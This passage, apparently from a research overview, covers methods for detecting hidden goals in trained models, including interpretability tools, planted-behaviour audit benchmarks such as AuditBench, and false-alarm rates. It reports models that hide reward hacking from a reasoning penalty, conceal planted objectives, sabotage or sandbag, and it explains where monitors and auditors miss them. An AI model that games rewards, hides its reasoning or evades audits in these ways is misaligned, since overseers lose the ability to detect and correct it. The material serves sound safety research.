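| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The model gets the highest reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it, but silence only helps because of the penalty. Training can favour this behaviour even if the model has no beliefs about a grader, so Google's case does not measure reward-seeking.

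During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on counting those terms would have wrongly concluded that reward hacking was declining.

If shortcuts increased as much as their signs did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% fall in vocabulary was much larger than this 10% fall in mentioned shortcuts, so the model may also have described the shortcuts it still mentioned more briefly or in milder words.

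The penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning reward hacking. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, such mentions stayed roughly constant throughout training. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Designers can still learn from reasoning they don't grade. Even at the end of the penalised run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. But some models may be better at controlling what they write. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

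Google could measure the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention only because it had another way to detect shortcuts in the solutions. Without an independent check, fewer mentions of shortcuts could mean either that the model has learned the intended rule or that it has learned to please its grader.

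## Examining the network and testing the auditors

Two systems can give the same outputs throughout training and still compute them differently. As a toy version of the CoinRun agent, let *c* be the direction of the coin and *r* the direction of the right-hand end, and suppose the agent moves according to

*y* = *w*<sub>c</sub>*c* + *w*<sub>r</sub>*r*.

The coin is always at the end in training, so *c* = *r* and only the sum of the two weights matters. The pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all fit perfectly. The agent behaves the same way in training with each pair, but anyone who reads the weights can see which rule it follows. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not rule out such evidence, because it covers only strategies that depend on behaviour.

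Real networks have too many weights to read in this way, so researchers mostly study activations, the numbers a network produces while processing an input. Researchers may be able to work out where the coin is from some activations, but this does not show that the coin affects what the agent does. The toy agent with weights (0, 1) receives the coin's direction as an input but ignores it. To find out whether a feature drives behaviour, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes.

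### Present but not used

In the wall test, the CoinRun agent's critic assigned high value to being next to the end wall, while the actor, the part that chooses moves, kept going right. Although the critic's estimates guide the actor's training, the agent does not use the critic when it chooses a move, so a goal found in the critic need not drive behaviour. Langosco and colleagues also mapped which pixels the critic's estimate was most sensitive to, and the map highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

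Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested how well current tools distinguish features a language model uses from features it merely represents. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those facts. A language model acting as investigator saw ten of a copy's decisions and the output of one tool, then had to predict the copy's other decisions.

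Some copies had also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and others had learned to give confident explanations based on the wrong facts. The table shows the percentage of decisions the investigator predicted correctly.

| Added to the ten decisions | No training in explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
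| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Only gradients and relevance patching helped consistently. Gradients measure how much the decision would change if the representation of each fact changed slightly, and relevance patching refines the same idea. Two other tools did not help consistently. The logit lens translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they point towards, and a sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features that ideally each have a recognisable meaning.

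Zhong and colleagues then examined what the tools' scores depended on. For relevance patching, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in scores. For the logit lens, it accounted for about 2%, while which fact was being scored accounted for 47%. The logit lens mostly detected that a fact, such as the car's colour, had appeared in the model's input, not whether it affected the decision.

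They also prove a limit on how much any such tool can help. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(*I*/2), where *I* is the information that its output gives about the next decision, beyond the known decisions and any explanation. A truthful explanation leaves little for a tool to add, which is why asking the model worked best in that case. But designers usually don't know whether an explanation is truthful.

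Even the useful tools improved accuracy by only three to six points, and the rules tested were far simpler than most that designers care about. When the rule involved four facts and there was no training in explanation, every method was right only 57–61% of the time.

### Changing what the network represents

A stronger test of a suspected goal is to edit it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' mice, which had trained with the cheese always in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. They first tested it in about 5,000 new mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it went to the cheese in roughly 71% of them. A formula based on three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the paths divided, predicted its choice 82% of the time. The mouse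 seemed to have both goals, and to be drawn to the cheese when the cheese was near.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, each roughly a map of the maze. In 11 of these grids, the high values followed the cheese when the researchers moved it. To check whether the mouse used this information, they replaced the 11 grids with those from a different maze:

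1. If the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the mouse's most likely move at the dividing point should stay the same. It changed in 11% of 200 mazes.
2. If the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should act as if its own cheese had moved. Its most likely move changed in 40% of mazes.

The difference shows that the grids influence the mouse largely through the position of the cheese. The 11% shows that something else in the grids also affects the mouse's moves.

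The researchers could redirect the mouse by setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. They measured this control by the average probability (a geometric mean) of each step along the path to the chosen square. In small mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so other parts of the network must also track cheese. It was harder to steer the mouse to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

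This is some of the clearest evidence that a trained agent contains a goal that researchers can find and alter. The 11 grids represent the cheese and drive the mouse's behaviour, but the mouse also tends to go to the corner, and its learned rule depends on both. Someone who had found only the grids might have wrongly concluded that the mouse had learned the intended rule.

Researchers can run a similar test on language models by removing a feature. If *h* is the list of activations at some point in the network and *v* is a direction of length 1 that seems to represent the feature, they replace *h* with

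*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

This removes only the part of *h* that lies along *v*. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports such a test on a direction linked to responses that "derail". Removing it at all 80 layers reduced derailed responses from 21 in 50 to 9 in 50 on one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 on the other. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed responses, so the effect did not come from disturbing the network in general. Some responses still derailed, so the direction accounts for most of the behaviour but not all of it.

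### Rules that people can read

Another approach is to train a system whose rule is readable from the start. A decision tree makes each choice by applying a series of simple tests, such as whether there is lava ahead. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) developed a way to train such trees directly by reinforcement learning and used it to detect goal misgeneralisation.

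The agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without stepping into lava. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task every time. But its tree, which checked what was in particular squares near the agent, contained only two rules. One kept an empty space on the agent's left, which made it follow the wall, and the other kept it from stepping into lava. The tree had no general way of going round lava or finding the goal. Marton predicted from the tree that the agent would fail if the goal and lava moved, and it got stuck in new grids where they were in random places. After retraining on varied grids, the agent solved them, and its new tree included steps for recognising the goal and walking into it.

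Here the designer found the wrong rule before building a discriminating case. Reading the tree worked because the tree was the agent itself. A common alternative is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to imitate it, but the tree may behave differently. Marton compared the rewards of the trained systems with those of the trees people would read. The gap was 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations for two versions of one imitation method, and close to zero for the directly trained trees. A designer who reads an imitation tree may therefore be studying a rule that the original system does not follow.

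The decision trees averaged about 50 nodes on a set of control tasks, small enough for a person to check. Marton notes that they work best where situations fall into clear categories, and that trees more than ten questions deep are difficult to train. Nobody can yet replace a large language model with a decision tree.

### Removing a concept during training

If researchers can find an unwanted concept in a network, they may be able to keep the model from learning to rely on it. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the subtraction above while the model trains on new data. It removes the directions that represent the concept both when the model produces its output and when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the weights. Training then cannot improve the score by making the model rely more on that concept, so the model has to fit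 the data in some other way. This changes which of several rules the model learns without changing the data.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with several others in nine experiments on five families of models. In each experiment, the training data taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. One dataset gave reckless advice about extreme sports in French, and the researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. Measuring both traits matters because a method that stops the model from learning anything would also prevent misalignment.

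On average, concept ablation gave a worse combination of the two results than the best alternatives, which included the researchers' own method. That method does roughly the opposite of ablation. It attaches a removable set of weights that already produces the unwanted trait, so that training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn it, and discards those weights afterward. The estimates were very uncertain and results varied greatly between experiments, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

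Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable. In the experiments, prompts that resembled this instruction could bring the behaviour back after training, even if they said the opposite. The models had apparently learned to behave badly under certain conditions, which a test without such prompts would have missed. The removable weights left fewer of these triggers.

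### Audits with known answers

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, either the model has no hidden rule or the auditor missed one. To measure how often auditors miss things, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask people or programs to find it without telling them what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score answers in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover the model's objective, and three succeeded. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. A sparse autoencoder was one of the tools that helped.

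Teams of experts are expensive, and they can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same problem to an AI investigator. It succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

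These results all concern one planted objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, created 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B to make broader comparisons possible. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that only appears to solve impossible problems. For each behaviour, they used two methods of planting it:

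- **Demonstrations:** the model trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Synthetic documents:** the model trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which it had supposedly shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One kind of training used example answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the other also penalised the models' original admissions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training produced 56 models.

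The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
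| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools make the model produce text outside its usual role as an assistant. One model, for instance, gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked there. The investigator then claimed to work at different companies, and discovered the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

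The improvement came from the helper model, which wrote many varied inputs for the technique. Without the helper model, the investigator did not use the plain-text tool at all in two thirds of the attempts where the tool was available.

Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. A sparse autoencoder raised the success rate for finding one model's hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but two of the tools with a helper reached 15 in 16. A tool can also expose the right evidence without helping an auditor reach the right conclusion. For the model with the fake code solutions, the sparse autoencoder found features about programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

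### Why documents were easier to detect

Success depended as much on how the researchers had planted a behaviour as on the tool. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with weaker secrecy training, but 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations with stronger secrecy training. Tools that used activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easier group. They made little difference for models trained on demonstrations with weaker secrecy training, and lowered success by almost four percentage points under both planting methods when secrecy training was stronger.

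A model trained on documents that describe the behaviour learns statements about itself that it can repeat, whereas demonstrations show the behaviour without naming it. Even after secrecy training, models trained on documents disclosed the behaviour more readily than those trained on demonstrations. Having the document-trained models continue plain text, a task similar to their training, exposed the behaviour in over 80% of attempts.

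The wording of documents can also reveal a planted fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that models with an implanted false belief often disclosed it when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. Quirks in the documents caused this, and the researchers recommend against describing the planted facts as surprising in such documents.

### Misses and false alarms

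AuditBench measures how often an investigator misses a model's hidden rule. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden rule, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. The chance falls to about 10% if the audit detects 58% of hidden rules, but only to 16% if it detects 22%. The designer rarely knows which detection rate applies, because it depends on how the model acquired its rule.

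The benchmark does not measure false alarms, because its investigator always makes ten guesses and succeeds if any one is correct. In a real audit, nobody knows which of the ten is right, or whether all of them are wrong.

False alarms can be common. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an AI auditor that read 50 answers from a Llama model with no planted behaviour. With the two more favourable prompts, the auditor correctly found no planted behaviour about half the time. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor was correct only 8% of the time, and it typically reported that the model wanted to maximise user engagement. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), human auditors looking for models that hid their abilities initially flagged all three harmless models.

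Suppose an auditor reports a hidden rule in 58% of models that have one and in 47% of those that do not. Reporting a hidden rule then multiplies the odds that the model has one by only 1.2, and reporting none multiplies them by 0.8, so neither result should change a designer's mind much.

Anthropic tested whether its audit procedure would miss saboteurs or wrongly flag harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues report that a person working with an AI investigator identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. Three detections in three tests are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

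### Planted rules and accidental ones

An audit with known answers measures how often auditors find planted rules, but rules that arise by accident in ordinary training may be harder or easier to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give a reason to expect that accidental rules are harder to find. The researchers compared the activations of 33 models before and after training on a narrow subject, using the first few words of unrelated web pages. The differences often revealed the subject. For example, in a model trained on false facts about baking, they were associated with words about cooking. An AI investigator given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the model. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed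 most of this evidence, so a behaviour learned during broad training might leave much less to find.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this more directly. They trained three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food, into small models using seven methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then used activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was only 10.8% when the researchers worked the habit into the data for one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how an accidental rule would arise. It was 16.3% for models that had learned the habit by imitating another model's answers.

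Mixing in unrelated text had no consistent effect here, contrary to what Minder and colleagues' result suggests. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the rates may differ for larger ones. Most of the successes also required the original model for comparison, but designers often have no version of their system known to lack the rule.

Planting a behaviour can also damage the model, making the behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method that kept the same hidden rules. The originals had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from that of the model they were trained from. The logit lens's results improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so its poor results in *Pando* may be partly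 due to damage to the models.

A better test would use accidental rules with known causes, such as the habits that TURF traced to Tülu 3's training data. Researchers could give auditors the model without the explanation and count how many of the habits they find. But tools such as SURF find habits through a model's visible behaviour, so this test would still omit rules that ordinary prompts do not reveal, and designers need internal evidence most for finding those rules.
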